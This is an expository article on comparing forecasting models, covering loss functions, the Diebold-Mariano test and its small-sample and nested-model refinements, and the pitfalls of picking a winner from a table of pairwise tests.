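# Choosing the best of many forecasting models: the limits of pairwise Diebold-Mariano tests and the multiple-comparison procedures that address them

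## Forecast losses, sampling error and the meaning of "best"

Forecast evaluation means judging predictions once the outcomes are known. A central bank with several models of inflation, for example, wants to know which to rely on. The standard tool is the Diebold-Mariano test, which the economists Francis Diebold and Roberto Mariano published in 1995 to compare two forecasts of the same thing. Researchers with more than two forecasts often run it on every pair and pick a winner from the table, but the separate tests do not support a single conclusion about which forecast is best. Other procedures compare many forecasts at once. One of them produces the model confidence set, a subset of the candidates that contains the best with a stated probability. All of these methods start from a number that scores each forecast error.

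### Errors and losses

A forecast error is the difference between the forecast and the outcome. If a shop expects to sell 10 units and sells 8, the error is 2 (some authors subtract in the opposite order and get −2). The textbook chapter *Error measures* notes that a single error is not enough to distinguish bad luck from a bad method. An evaluator therefore scores many errors and averages the scores.

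The score is called the loss, and lower is better. The two most common losses are the absolute error, which drops the sign, and the squared error. For the shop, these are 2 and 4. Their averages over an evaluation period are the mean absolute error and the mean squared error.

Squaring gives large errors more weight, which can change which forecast ranks first. In an example from *Error measures*, sales alternate between 10 and 12 for ten months. One forecast is always 11, so it is off by 1 every month. Another follows the zigzag but is half a unit too low every month. The zigzag forecast has the lower mean absolute error, 0.5 against 1, and the lower mean squared error, 0.25 against 1. If sales in one of the months at 10 were 20 instead and the forecasts stayed the same, the zigzag forecast would still have the lower mean absolute error, 1.5 against 1.8, but the flat forecast would have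 the lower mean squared error, 9 against 11.25.

For probability forecasts of a yes-or-no event, the usual loss is the Brier score, the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it does not. A forecaster who gives rain a 70% chance scores 0.09 if it rains and 0.49 if it stays dry. *LLM-as-a-Prophet* (2025), which ranks language models as forecasters, uses the Brier score because it is proper, meaning that the true probabilities achieve the best expected score. If the true chance of rain is 60%, stating 60% gives an expected score of 0.24, while claiming that rain is certain gives 0.40, so exaggerating worsens the score on average. Some authors, including Petropoulos, Apiletti and colleagues in *Forecasting* (2020), put a minus sign in front of the score, which turns it from a loss, where lower is better, into a reward, where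 higher is better.

### Superior or merely lucky

Diebold (2012), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy, Twenty Years Later*, supposes that an economist has two sets of forecasts of US inflation, one from the Survey of Professional Forecasters and the other from the prices of inflation-indexed bonds. Over the sample, the survey has a mean squared error of 1.80 and the bonds 1.92. One of the two would have the lower error in any particular sample even if they were equally good over the long run, so the economist still has to find out whether the survey is "truly superior or merely lucky".

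Economists want to compare forecasts by expected loss, the average loss a forecast would have over the whole population of periods. Nobody can observe expected loss. The average over $n$ periods only estimates it, and a different stretch of history would have given a different estimate. Forecasts with the same expected loss have equal predictive ability, even if their sample averages differ. Pohle, Zahn and Lerch (2026) observe in *Uncertainty Quantification in Forecast Comparisons* that researchers seldom report confidence intervals with their average scores, and more often report p-values from Diebold-Mariano tests.

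To judge the gap between two forecasts, write $L_{i,t}$ for the loss of forecast $i$ in period $t$. The loss differential between forecasts $i$ and $j$ is

$$d_{ij,t} = L_{i,t} - L_{j,t}.$$

The loss differential is negative in periods when $i$ did better. Its sample average is the difference between the two average losses, which is −0.12 for the survey against the bonds. Its expected value, which Hansen, Lunde and Nason (2011) write as $\mu_{ij}$ in *The Model Confidence Set*, is the difference between the two expected losses.

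The average loss differential can have a much smaller standard error (the typical size of its sampling error) than either average loss, because forecasters see much the same information and make many of the same mistakes. An unforeseen oil shock, for example, raises both losses in the same month, and subtracting one from the other removes what they have in common. To judge a comparison, the evaluator therefore needs the period-by-period losses, or at least the correlation between them, and not just two average losses with their own error bars.

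### What "best" refers to

The candidate set is the list of forecasts or models under comparison, and the best set consists of the candidates with the lowest expected loss. In the notation of Hansen and colleagues, a candidate $i$ belongs to the best set if $\mu_{ij} \le 0$ for every rival $j$. The best set can contain more than one candidate, because several may tie for the lowest expected loss. Sample averages almost never tie, so ranking by average loss almost always produces a single winner, even when several candidates are equally good in the population.

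Which models belong in the best set depends on the loss function, and changing the loss can change the ranking however much data there is. *Making and Evaluating Point Forecasts* (Gneiting, 2009) simulates three forecasters who predict a volatile asset value one day ahead, 100,000 times. The statistician knows the process that generates the values and reports the true mean for each day. The optimist always predicts 5 and the pessimist always predicts 0.05. Under squared error the statistician comes first with an average loss of 5.07, against 7.61 for the pessimist and 22.73 for the optimist. Under absolute error the pessimist narrowly beats the statistician, 0.96 to 0.97. If the evaluator divides each absolute error by the forecast, the optimist comes first. The first two rankings differ because the mean of a distribution minimises expected squared error while the median minimises expected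 absolute error, and in this skewed process the median is less than half the mean. A forecaster who knows the process and reports the median has an average absolute error of 0.86, lower than that of all three.

Gneiting's remedy is to announce the loss in advance, or to name the target (mean, median, some quantile) and use a loss that fits it. This helps a good deal, but many losses fit the same target, and although they all rank the perfect forecast first, they can disagree about imperfect ones. *Characterizing M-estimators using canonical divergences from information geometry* (2026) gives an example in which two forecasters predict the average split of a whole into three shares, truly 45%, 45% and 10%. Squared error ranks one forecaster higher and Kullback-Leibler loss, which uses logarithms of ratios, ranks the other higher, though both losses are legitimate for a mean. *Enforcing tail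 calibration when training probabilistic forecast models* (2025) notes that the ranking of imperfect probability forecasts also generally depends on the proper score chosen.

Practitioners disagree about whether to use several error measures. In the review by Petropoulos and colleagues, Anastasios Panagiotelis recommends a diverse set of them when benchmarking a new method, while Stephan Kolassa writes that judging one point forecast by several measures usually makes no sense. Kolassa seems right when the forecast is a single number meant for a single purpose. Anyone who reports several losses should expect a separate set of best models for each.

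Hansen and colleagues also assume that $\mu_{ij}$ is the same in every period. If one model does better in recessions and another in booms, the average gap in loss depends on how many recessions the sample contains, and the result applies to a population of periods with that mix.

Hansen and colleagues' own study of US inflation forecasts shows that the best forecast depends on both the period and the candidates. James Stock and Mark Watson had argued in 1999 for Phillips curve-type models, which link inflation to economic slack. Andrew Atkeson and Lee Ohanian replied in 2001 that such models hardly beat a forecast of no change. Both pairs compared models with a no-change forecast, but Stock and Watson's used last month's inflation rate, while Atkeson and Ohanian's used the rate over the past year. Hansen and colleagues split the evaluation sample into an early period of volatile inflation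 and a later, calmer one. The past-year version had the lowest mean squared error of all the forecasts in the later period, and the last-month version did poorly in both. Much of the dispute therefore depended on which no-change forecast was among the candidates.

### The vocabulary of testing

A null hypothesis is the claim being tested. In Diebold's example, it is that survey and bond forecasts of inflation have the same expected loss. The evaluator computes a test statistic that measures how far the data are from what would be expected if the null hypothesis were true. For two forecasts, this is usually the DM statistic, the average loss differential divided by its estimated standard error. The p-value is the probability of a statistic at least as extreme as the observed one if the null hypothesis were true. By convention, the evaluator rejects the null hypothesis when the p-value is at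 or below a cut-off chosen beforehand, usually 0.05.

The p-value is not the probability that the null hypothesis is true, as Wasserstein and Lazar state on behalf of the American Statistical Association in *The ASA Statement on p-Values*. A large p-value also does not establish that two forecasts are equally good, because a test on a short sample can miss a large difference in accuracy. Greenland, Senn and colleagues (2016), in *Statistical tests, P values, confidence intervals, and power*, add that the calculation assumes everything else in the analysis is in order, including that nobody chose to present the result because its p-value was small. An evaluator who scans a table of tests for the lowest p-values violates that assumption.

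Power, the probability that a procedure detects a real difference, rises with the size of the difference and the length of the sample. Greenland and colleagues calculate that if a difference is real and two independent studies each have a typical 80% power, both will detect it at most 64% of the time, and in 32% of cases only one will. So two evaluations of the same pair of forecasts can easily appear to contradict each other.

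With many tests, the evaluator has to decide which kind of mistake to limit. Let $R$ be the number of null hypotheses rejected and $V$ the number of those that are true. The family-wise error rate is $P(V \ge 1)$, the probability of at least one false rejection. *Controlling the False Discovery Rate* (Benjamini and Hochberg, 1995) introduced the false discovery rate as a less strict alternative. It is the expected value of $V/R$, with the ratio set to zero when there are no rejections. If one of twenty rejections is false, a family-wise error has occurred, but only 5% of the rejections are wrong. If every null hypothesis is true, any rejection is false and the two rates are equal. Otherwise the false discovery rate can be no higher than the family-wise rate, so a procedure that limits only the false discovery rate can reject more often and has more power.

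Benjamini and Hochberg reserve the stricter standard for cases where one error is likely to spoil the overall conclusion, such as choosing a single treatment from those that tested better than the standard treatment. Choosing a single forecast from a table seems to be the same kind of decision.

### Standard errors when periods depend on each other

All these tests require an estimate of how much an average loss differential would vary from sample to sample. The ordinary formula works when periods are independent, but they often are not, because a forecaster who misses a turning point tends to miss it for several months running. In a comparison of two macroeconomic models, Pohle and colleagues found that allowing for dependence between periods roughly doubled the width of the confidence band.

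The block bootstrap is one way to allow for dependence between neighbouring periods. An ordinary bootstrap builds an artificial sample by drawing single periods at random, with replacement, which destroys that dependence. The block bootstrap draws runs of consecutive periods instead. *The Jackknife and the Bootstrap for General Stationary Observations* (Kunsch, 1989) gave the method a firm theoretical basis. *Bootstraps for Time Series* (Bühlmann, 2002) illustrates it with 512 observations and blocks of 8. The computer lists every run of 8 consecutive observations, including overlapping ones, draws 64 runs at random and joins them into a new series of 512. It then recomputes the average and repeats the process many times. The spread of these averages estimates the sampling error. When there are several forecasts, the computer draws the same periods for all of them, which preserves the correlation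 between their losses.

The method's main weakness is that its results depend on the block length, which is hard to choose. Blocks that are too short break up the dependence in the data, and very long ones leave few distinct blocks to draw from. In theory, the best length for estimating a variance grows with the cube root of the sample size, but the constant of proportionality depends on the data, and Bühlmann concedes that the length has no practical interpretation to guide the choice. Pohle and colleagues also warn that the method tends to understate the variance when dependence is strong and the sample is small.

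### Five forecasts, A to E

An invented example will help compare the procedures. Five forecasts of the same series, A to E, have average losses of 1.00, 1.10, 1.16, 1.24 and 1.40 over a long sample. Each of the ten pairwise differences in average loss has a standard error of 0.08. The table gives the row forecast's average loss minus the column forecast's.

| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
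| B | 0.10 | | | |
| C | 0.16 | 0.06 | | |
| D | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.08 | |
| E | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.24 | 0.16 |

The common standard error comes from assuming that the five average losses have equal variances $v$ and that every pair has the same correlation $\rho$. The variance of any difference is then $2v(1-\rho)$, which here equals $0.08^2 = 0.0064$. Real forecasts rarely meet these assumptions, because two versions of one model usually have more highly correlated losses than two unrelated models.

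Under the same assumption, the gap between B and A and the gap between C and A have a correlation of exactly one half, whatever the value of $\rho$, because both contain A's average loss. If A's average loss is low by chance, all four of its rivals look worse against it than they should.

Model A has the lowest average loss in the sample, but before any test, the set of best models could still be A alone, B alone, A and B together, or any other of the 31 non-empty subsets of the five models.

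## The Diebold-Mariano test for two forecasts

Suppose forecast A has a lower average loss than forecast C, and an evaluator wants to know whether the gap is larger than sampling error would normally produce. Diebold and Mariano (1991), in *Comparing Predictive Accuracy I*, an early version of the 1995 article, proposed a test that works with a wide range of loss functions, including asymmetric ones. The forecast errors may be biased, non-normal, correlated over time and correlated between the two forecasters. The test is this flexible because it requires assumptions only about the loss differential. The evaluator therefore does not need to know how the forecasts were made, and they can come from surveys, market prices or a consultant's undisclosed model.

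### The calculation

The loss differential in period $t$ is $d_t$, and its average over $T$ periods is $\bar d$. The null hypothesis is that $E(d_t)=0$. Most of the difficulty in testing it is in estimating the standard error of $\bar d$.

The ordinary formula for independent periods, the variance of the differentials divided by $T$, fails for forecasts made more than one period ahead even when the forecaster makes the best possible use of the available information. Suppose a forecaster predicts inflation three months ahead, every month. The March forecast for June goes wrong because of news in April, May and June, and the April forecast for July because of news in May, June and July. The two errors share the news of May and June. The errors for June and August share only June's news, and those for June and September share none. In general, the error of an optimal forecast $h$ steps ahead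 is a sum of the last $h$ shocks,

$$e_{t+h} = \varepsilon_{t+h} + \theta_1\varepsilon_{t+h-1} + \dots + \theta_{h-1}\varepsilon_{t+1},$$

so errors are correlated up to lag $h-1$ and no further. The 1995 article therefore estimates the long-run variance of the differential by adding the autocovariances up to that lag:

$$\hat\omega^2 = \hat\gamma_0 + 2\sum_{j=1}^{h-1}\hat\gamma_j, \qquad \hat\gamma_j = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=j+1}^{T}(d_t-\bar d)(d_{t-j}-\bar d).$$

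Here $\hat\gamma_0$ is the ordinary variance and $\hat\gamma_j$ the covariance between differentials $j$ periods apart. Each covariance counts twice because, in the variance of a sum, every pair of periods appears in both orders. The DM statistic is

$$DM = \frac{\bar d}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2/T}}.$$

If the null hypothesis is true, the Diebold-Mariano statistic approximately follows a standard normal distribution in large samples, so the evaluator rejects the null at the 5% level when the statistic lies outside ±1.96.

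For C minus A, the average differential is 0.16 and the standard error is 0.08, so the statistic is 2.0 and the two-sided p-value is about 0.046. This standard error could come, for example, from 400 monthly forecasts made three months ahead, with $\hat\gamma_0=1.60$, $\hat\gamma_1=0.32$ and $\hat\gamma_2=0.16$. The long-run variance is then $1.60+2(0.32+0.16)=2.56$, and $\sqrt{2.56/400}=0.08$. Ignoring the two autocovariances would give a standard error of 0.063, a statistic of 2.53 and a p-value of 0.011, making the evidence look much stronger than it is.

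The DM statistic is also the t-statistic on the constant in a regression of $d_t$ on a constant alone, computed with standard errors that are robust to autocorrelation. The estimated constant is $\bar d$. Diebold notes that an evaluator can then add explanatory variables. A recession indicator, for example, shows whether the gap in loss between the two forecasts changes over the business cycle.

### When the differential is not stable

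The normal approximation requires the loss differential to be covariance stationary, meaning that its mean, variance and autocovariances stay the same over time. Economic series often violate this condition, but the differential may satisfy it even when the losses do not. In Diebold's example, the losses are $x_t+\varepsilon_{1t}$ and $x_t+\varepsilon_{2t}$, where the common component $x_t$ wanders without settling at a level. Subtracting one loss from the other removes $x_t$ and leaves $\varepsilon_{1t}-\varepsilon_{2t}$, which is stationary. Because forecasters share much of their information, a good deal of the instability in their errors may cancel in this way. Diebold treats the assumption as an approximation that the evaluator can check by plotting the differential and testing it for trends and breaks.

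Sometimes the check fails because one forecast leads for some years and the other leads later. Harvey, Leybourne and Zu (2024), in *Testing for Equal Average Forecast Accuracy in Possibly Unstable Environments*, study the null hypothesis that two such forecasts are equally accurate on average over the evaluation period. The usual variance estimator subtracts the full-sample average from every differential, so a long lead by one forecast enters the calculation as very persistent noise. As the sample grows, the estimated variance diverges and the probability of a false rejection falls to zero instead of 5%. The test also becomes worse at detecting small real differences. Subtracting a local average, computed from nearby periods, removes both problems. The hypothesis still concerns only past accuracy. If one forecast led for ten years and then trailed for ten, the two could be equally accurate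 on average but would be unlikely to have even chances next year.

### Short samples

Economists often have only a few dozen forecasts to evaluate, which makes the estimate $\hat\omega^2$ unreliable. Shin and Schor (2026), in *ForeComp*, simulated pairs of equally good forecasts over 75 periods and applied the original test at the 5% level. The test wrongly rejected the null hypothesis 4.7% of the time for forecasts one step ahead and 16% of the time for forecasts twelve steps ahead.

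The variance estimate can be negative, which leaves the test statistic undefined. *Forecast Evaluation Tests and Negative Long-run Variance Estimates in Small Samples* (Harvey, Leybourne and Whitehouse, 2017) reports simulations in which this happened in about 20% of samples of 16 forecasts made six steps ahead, and in over 40% of samples of 8. Diebold and Mariano (1995) expected such cases to be rare and suggested treating a negative variance as zero, which means automatically rejecting the null hypothesis. In the worst cases, this rule made a test that should reject a true null hypothesis 10% of the time reject it almost 50% of the time.

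David Harvey, Stephen Leybourne and Paul Newbold proposed the standard small-sample correction in 1997. It shrinks the statistic,

$$DM^{*} = \left[\frac{T+1-2h+h(h-1)/T}{T}\right]^{1/2} DM,$$

and replaces the normal distribution with Student's t with $T-1$ degrees of freedom, which has fatter tails. With 400 forecasts three steps ahead, a statistic of 2.0 becomes 1.99 and the p-value rises only from 0.046 to 0.048. With 40 forecasts it becomes 1.87 and the p-value is 0.068. The correction helps but does not go far enough at long horizons: in the twelve-step simulation by Shin and Schor, it reduced false rejections from 16% to 11%.

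Later work deals with the cause, which is that the standard error is itself a noisy estimate. Conventional theory treats that noise as negligible. The alternative, which econometricians call fixed-smoothing asymptotics, builds it into the critical values. In the version by Nicholas Kiefer and Timothy Vogelsang, the evaluator gives autocovariances declining weights out to a lag $M$ (the bandwidth), which guarantees that the variance estimate is not negative. The critical value then depends on $b=M/T$. For a two-sided 5% test it is

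$$1.9600+2.9694\,b+0.4160\,b^2-0.5324\,b^3,$$

which is 2.64 when $T=40$ and $M=9$. Another version estimates the variance from the $m$ slowest cycles in the differential and uses a t distribution with $2m$ degrees of freedom.

The choice of critical value can determine whether the test rejects equal accuracy. Shin and Schor compare forecasts of current-quarter US output growth from the Survey of Professional Forecasters with a no-change forecast over the 40 quarters from 2007 to 2016. The original DM statistic is 2.79. Declining weights with a short bandwidth give 2.24, which exceeds the critical value of 1.96, so the evaluator rejects. A bandwidth of 9 gives 2.26, but the critical value is now 2.64, so the evaluator does not reject. In their simulations with 75 periods, tests with the longer bandwidth falsely rejected 10% to 12% of the time with normal critical values and 4% to 5% of the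 time with the adjusted ones.

Coroneo and Iacone (2020), in *Comparing predictive accuracy in small samples using fixed-smoothing asymptotics*, found a similar pattern in the survey's unemployment forecasts. For the current quarter, again over 2007 to 2016, the original statistic was 2.83 and the one with declining weights was 1.81. The original formula assumes no autocorrelation at this short horizon, but the differential's first autocorrelation was 0.67, mainly because the errors of the no-change forecast were persistent. Such autocorrelation is common, because the rule of stopping at lag $h-1$ assumes optimal forecasts, while researchers choose no-change benchmarks for their simplicity.

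Coroneo and Iacone conclude that part of the survey's apparent advantage was spurious, but failing to reject with 40 observations is weak evidence for either side. Shin and Schor adjusted every test to have the same rate of false rejections and found that, with 75 periods, none detected a real difference in one-step forecasts more than 13% of the time. With 1,000 periods, the tests using adjusted critical values detected it about 80% of the time.

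Harvey and colleagues recommend the 1997 correction for one-step forecasts, where it had clearly more power than the slow-cycle test in their smallest samples, and the slow-cycle test for longer horizons. But their one-step simulations contained no autocorrelation. When Coroneo and Iacone introduced strong autocorrelation, the uncorrected one-step test rejected a true null hypothesis 13% of the time even with 120 forecasts. Fixed-smoothing critical values therefore look like the safer default unless the differential shows little autocorrelation. *Survey density forecast comparison in small samples* (Coroneo, Iacone and Profumo, 2024) reports that they also work for forecasts of whole probability distributions. Very strong dependence remains a problem. *Testing for equal predictive accuracy with strong dependence* (Coroneo and Iacone, 2024) shows that the DM test loses power as autocorrelation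 rises, and that beyond a certain threshold it has no power and rejects true null hypotheses.

### Nested and overlapping models

Many forecasts come from models whose coefficients the researcher estimates from past data. A hypothesis about the models with their ideal coefficients is then different from a hypothesis about the forecasts the estimated models produce.

A small example makes the difference visible. Let $y_t=\mu+\varepsilon_t$, where the shocks are independent and have variance 1. The small model always predicts zero. The large model predicts $\hat m_t$, the average of past observations. The small model is nested in the large one, because it is the large model with $\mu$ fixed at zero. Under squared error the loss differential is

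$$d_t = y_t^2-(y_t-\hat m_t)^2 = 2y_t\hat m_t-\hat m_t^2.$$

If $\mu$ is zero, $\hat m_t$ and $d_t$ converge to zero in every period as the researcher adds data. The numerator and denominator of the DM statistic then also converge to zero, and their ratio need not follow a normal distribution.

Corradi and Swanson (2012), in *A Survey of Recent Advances in Forecast Accuracy Comparison Testing*, credit Kenneth West's 1996 article with a variant of the test that allows for estimation error in certain contexts. Estimation error can be ignored in large samples if the researcher estimates and evaluates the models with the same loss function, or if the evaluation sample is small relative to the estimation sample. When the models are nested, the test statistic does not follow a normal distribution even if one of these conditions holds. Todd Clark and Michael McCracken derived distributions for such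 cases, which depend on the details of the comparison.

In practice, a rejection by the conventional test in favour of the larger model may still be informative. On a user forum for Estima's *DMARIANO* procedure, Clark writes that the test is conservative for short-horizon forecasts, so such a rejection is a good sign that the larger model is more accurate. The example suggests why. If $\mu$ is zero and the researcher estimates it by averaging the last $R$ observations, noise in the average raises the large model's expected squared error to $1+1/R$, compared with 1 for the small model. The large model has to overcome this disadvantage before it can forecast more accurately. In Clark and McCracken's simulations, a bootstrap is more accurate than the conventional test, but it takes more programming.

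Models can also overlap without being nested. One inflation model might use unemployment and oil prices, and another unemployment and money growth. If neither oil nor money helps, both reduce to the same forecast, and the researcher cannot know this beforehand. Corradi, Fosten and Gutknecht (2024), in *Predictive Ability Tests with Possibly Overlapping Models*, handle every case with one statistic by adding artificial noise:

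$$\frac{\sqrt{T}\,\bar d+\eta\,\frac{1}{\sqrt T}\sum_t z_t}{\sqrt{\hat\omega^2+\eta^2\,\frac1T\sum_t z_t^2}}.$$

The $z_t$ are random draws from a standard normal distribution, and $\eta$ is a small number that shrinks as the sample grows. If the variance of the differential is well above zero, the noise becomes negligible. If the variance is close to zero, the noise dominates the numerator and denominator and keeps the ratio normal. In their simulations, the ordinary test rejected too rarely for overlapping models and too often for distinct ones, while the new test stayed close to its nominal rate. A drawback is that two evaluators with the same data but different random draws can get different p-values, and in a borderline case they could disagree about the result.

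### Comparing methods, and conditional predictive ability

In 2006, Raffaella Giacomini and Halbert White instead changed the hypothesis to compare forecasting methods, where a method includes the model, the way of estimating it and the length of the estimation window. The researcher estimates each model on a rolling window of fixed length, so estimation error never disappears. The DM statistic and its normal critical values are then valid for nested models too.

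In the example, the zero forecast has an expected squared error of $1+\mu^2$ and the rolling average has one of $1+1/R$. If $\mu=0.2$ and the window holds $R=25$ observations, both equal 1.04, so the two methods forecast equally well even though the zero model is false and the other is true. With a window of 100, the rolling average has the lower expected error, 1.01 against 1.04. Shin and Schor create equally good forecasts in their simulations the same way.

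Giacomini and White also proposed a test of conditional predictive ability. Its null hypothesis is that nobody could predict, from the information available when the forecasts are made, which of the two will do better:

$$E(d_{t+h}\mid \mathcal F_t)=0,$$

where $\mathcal F_t$ is that information. The evaluator can test it by adding variables from $\mathcal F_t$, such as the latest loss differential or the state of the economy, to the regression on a constant, and testing whether all the coefficients are zero. Two forecasts may have equal expected loss overall while one is reliably better in recessions. The unconditional test has nothing to detect in that case, but a central bank choosing a forecast in a recession would want to know.

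This null hypothesis is hard to satisfy. In the example, the expected differential given the current average $\hat m$ is $\hat m(2\mu-\hat m)$, which is zero only if $\hat m$ equals 0 or $2\mu$. So the conditional hypothesis fails in almost every period, even when the two methods are equally good overall. Corradi and colleagues report a broader criticism by Yinchu Zhu and Allan Timmermann, who showed in 2020 that the rolling-window hypothesis can hold only under a restrictive limit on how long dependence in the data lasts.

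### Forecasts or models?

Diebold objects to much of this literature because, he writes, he and Mariano designed the test to compare forecasts, and economists use it to compare models. They typically hold back the last part of the data, estimate the models on the rest, produce "forecasts" of the held-back part and run a DM-type test. He concedes that a speculative remark at the end of the 1995 article encouraged this use.

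His argument is that holding data back wastes it. When the question is which of two nested linear models with normal errors is right, the most powerful test is the classical F-test, which uses the whole sample. A Bayesian comparison also conditions on all the data. For many models at once, information criteria estimate out-of-sample accuracy by penalising in-sample fit. For a linear regression with $k$ coefficients, the Akaike and Schwarz criteria amount to

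$$AIC = e^{2k/T}\,\text{MSE}, \qquad SIC = T^{k/T}\,\text{MSE},$$

where MSE is the in-sample mean squared error. With 100 observations and 5 coefficients, the first raises the MSE by 11% and the second by 26%. The penalties guard against overfitting, which is the usual reason for holding data back. A held-back sample is not even a secure guard, since a researcher can try several split dates and report the most favourable. *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* adds to his case, because *Equivalence Between Out-of-Sample Forecast Comparisons and Wald Statistics* links out-of-sample comparisons of mean squared error to a conventional test of whether coefficients are zero.

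Defenders of out-of-sample comparison can reply that forecasters often want to choose the best method, which may not be the true model, as the example with $\mu=0.2$ shows. Coroneo and Iacone add that researchers often compare forecasts from models for which nobody can work out the effect of estimation error, and that the Giacomini-White framework covers these. Diebold himself finds out-of-sample comparison useful for studying particular historical episodes, and cites research that found stock returns predictable in recessions but not in expansions. For macroeconomic data, he insists that these comparisons use the figures available at the time, because statistical agencies revise them later.

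The two positions conflict less than their tone suggests. An economist who wants to know whether money growth belongs in an inflation equation should use all the data. Someone choosing between two existing forecasting routines, or between a survey and a model, needs their actual forecasting record. A full-sample criterion cannot be applied to a survey, because a survey has no underlying model.

### What a rejection and a non-rejection mean

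With a p-value of 0.046 for C against A, an evaluator who uses the 5% level rejects equal expected loss and concludes that A's is lower, for this loss function, this horizon and the kind of periods in the sample. A may not have the smaller loss in most individual periods, because a few large misses by C could account for the whole gap. The size of A's advantage is also uncertain. The 95% confidence interval, 0.16 plus or minus 1.96 standard errors, runs from 0.003 to 0.317, so the advantage could be trivial or nearly a third of A's own average loss. Even if the true gap were exactly 0.16, a test on a second sample of the same length would reject only about 52% of the time. The test of this pair also doesn't show how A compares with B, D and E.

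For B against A, the gap is 0.10, the statistic 1.25 and the p-value 0.21, so the evaluator does not reject. The interval, from −0.057 to 0.257, contains zero but also 0.16, the gap that led to rejection for C. To show that A and B are nearly equal, the evaluator would need an interval narrow enough to exclude every difference that matters in practice. If differences of 0.05 matter, the sample would have to be about ten times as long, even if its gap were exactly zero.

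## What a table of pairwise tests can and cannot show

Comparing a large collection of forecasts takes a procedure that controls for multiple comparisons, according to the survey *Beyond Point Forecasts* (2026). A table of pairwise tests for the five forecasts A to E shows why. Dividing each gap in average loss by the common standard error of 0.08 gives these DM statistics, with an asterisk where the statistic exceeds 1.96:

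| | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B | 1.25 | | | |
| C | 2.00* | 0.75 | | |
| D | 3.00* | 1.75 | 1.00 | |
| E | 5.00* | 3.75* | 3.00* | 2.00* |

Six of the ten pairs differ at the 5% level. A has the lowest average loss and beats three of its four rivals at that level. For several reasons, these results do not establish that A is the best forecast.

### False differences among many pairs

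A list of $m$ candidates contains $m(m-1)/2$ pairs, which is 45 for 10 candidates and 4,950 for 100. If all the candidates were equally accurate, tests at the 5% level would still reject equal accuracy for about 5% of the pairs on average. That is two or three false differences among 10 candidates and nearly 250 among 100.

The chance of at least one false difference is harder to calculate, because pairs that share a forecast give related results. It has an exact answer when the average losses are normal with equal variances and equal correlations, as in the running example. Some pair differs significantly exactly when the highest and lowest averages do, so only the range matters. After rescaling, the differences between the averages behave like differences between $m$ independent standard normal variables. Each difference then has a standard error of $\sqrt2$, and the test rejects when it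 exceeds $w = 1.96\sqrt2 \approx 2.77$. The chance that the range exceeds $w$ is

$$1 - m\int_{-\infty}^{\infty}\varphi(z)\,\big[\Phi(z+w)-\Phi(z)\big]^{m-1}\,dz,$$

where $\varphi$ is the standard normal density and $\Phi$ its cumulative distribution. Inside the integral, one forecast has the lowest value, $z$, and each of the other $m-1$ lies within $w$ above it. The factor $m$ appears because any of the forecasts could be the lowest. For two forecasts the formula gives 0.05, as it should. Numerical integration gives the rest:

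| Equally good candidates | Pairs | Average number of false differences | Chance of at least one | Chance if the tests were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 3 | 0.15 | 0.12 | 0.14 |
| 5 | 10 | 0.5 | 0.29 | 0.40 |
| 10 | 45 | 2.25 | 0.63 | 0.90 |
| 20 | 190 | 9.5 | 0.92 | over 0.99 |

The overlap between pairs makes a table less likely to contain any false differences, but it also makes false differences cluster. With ten equally good forecasts, a table that contains any false differences contains between three and four on average. A forecast whose average loss is high by chance can lose to several rivals, and the asterisks in its row then look like consistent evidence, though they all reflect the same bad luck.

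### Groups that overlap

The models in the example cannot be sorted into groups of equals, a common way to summarise such a table, because A differs significantly from C but neither differs significantly from B. With a common standard error, two forecasts differ significantly when their averages are more than 0.157 apart. B lies between A and C, 0.10 from A and 0.06 from C, so A and C are 0.16 apart.

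If A and B have equal expected loss, and B and C do too, then A and C must also have equal expected loss. An evaluator who rejects equality for A and C must therefore conclude that at least one of the other two equalities is false, although the tests do not identify which. The test results are consistent if "not significantly different" means only that the data are insufficient to rank the two models. The non-rejections form two overlapping groups, A with B and B with C and D, while E stands alone. The table gives no basis for assigning B to only one of its two groups.

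Significant wins are transitive. If forecast A significantly beats B, and B significantly beats C, then A also significantly beats C. The gap in average loss between A and C is the sum of the other two gaps, and its standard error cannot exceed the sum of their standard errors. This holds as long as the evaluator uses the same variance estimator, with the same bandwidth, for every pair, and the estimator cannot produce negative variances.

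### Unequal standard errors

In practice, the differences in average loss between pairs of forecasts rarely have the same standard error. Suppose forecasts P, Q and R have average losses of 1.00, 1.05 and 1.10. Q is a minor variant of P, so their losses move together and the difference in their average losses has a standard error of 0.02. R comes from an unrelated method, and its difference from P has a standard error of 0.08. The DM statistic is 2.5 for Q against P and 1.25 for R against P, so P is significantly better than Q, the second best forecast, but not significantly better than R, the worst.

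A researcher who drops every model found significantly worse than another would drop Q and keep R. This is reasonable if the goal is to find which models might be the best. The 95% interval for Q's disadvantage against P runs from 0.011 to 0.089, so Q is probably worse than P, while the interval for R runs from −0.057 to 0.257, so R could be better than P. It would be a bad way to rank Q and R, though, because anyone forced to choose between them should prefer Q on this evidence. An erratic forecast can also survive such a table because its losses are too noisy for the test to reject it.

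However uneven the standard errors are, the results cannot run in a circle when every forecast faces the same loss function over the same periods. The average differential is then just the difference between two average losses, so that

$$\bar d_{PQ}+\bar d_{QR}+\bar d_{RP}=0.$$

For P to beat Q, Q to beat R and R to beat P, all three terms would have to be negative, and three negative numbers cannot add up to zero.

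The argument fails if forecasters miss some periods and the evaluator compares each pair on the periods they share. Suppose that three participants in a survey each skip a third of it, and that their average losses are as follows:

| | Years 1–5 | Years 6–10 | Years 11–15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 1 | absent | 2 |
| Q | 2 | 1 | absent |
| R | absent | 2 | 1 |

P and Q overlap only in the first five years, when P did better. Q and R overlap in the next five, when Q did better, and P and R overlap in the last five, when R did better. With enough observations, all three differences could be highly significant, even though each participant has the same overall average of 1.5. Software that drops missing periods separately for each pair can produce such circular rankings without warning, so the evaluator should first check that every cell in the table uses the same periods.

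### Declaring a winner

A is the best only if it forecasts better than every rival, so its three significant wins do not make up for the lack of one against B.

Selection is also a problem, because the evaluator usually tests A after seeing that it came first in the same data. If five forecasts are equally good, one chosen in advance has about an 8% chance of significantly beating at least one of the other four. The forecast that comes first has a 29% chance, because it significantly beats at least one other whenever the gap between first and last is large enough.

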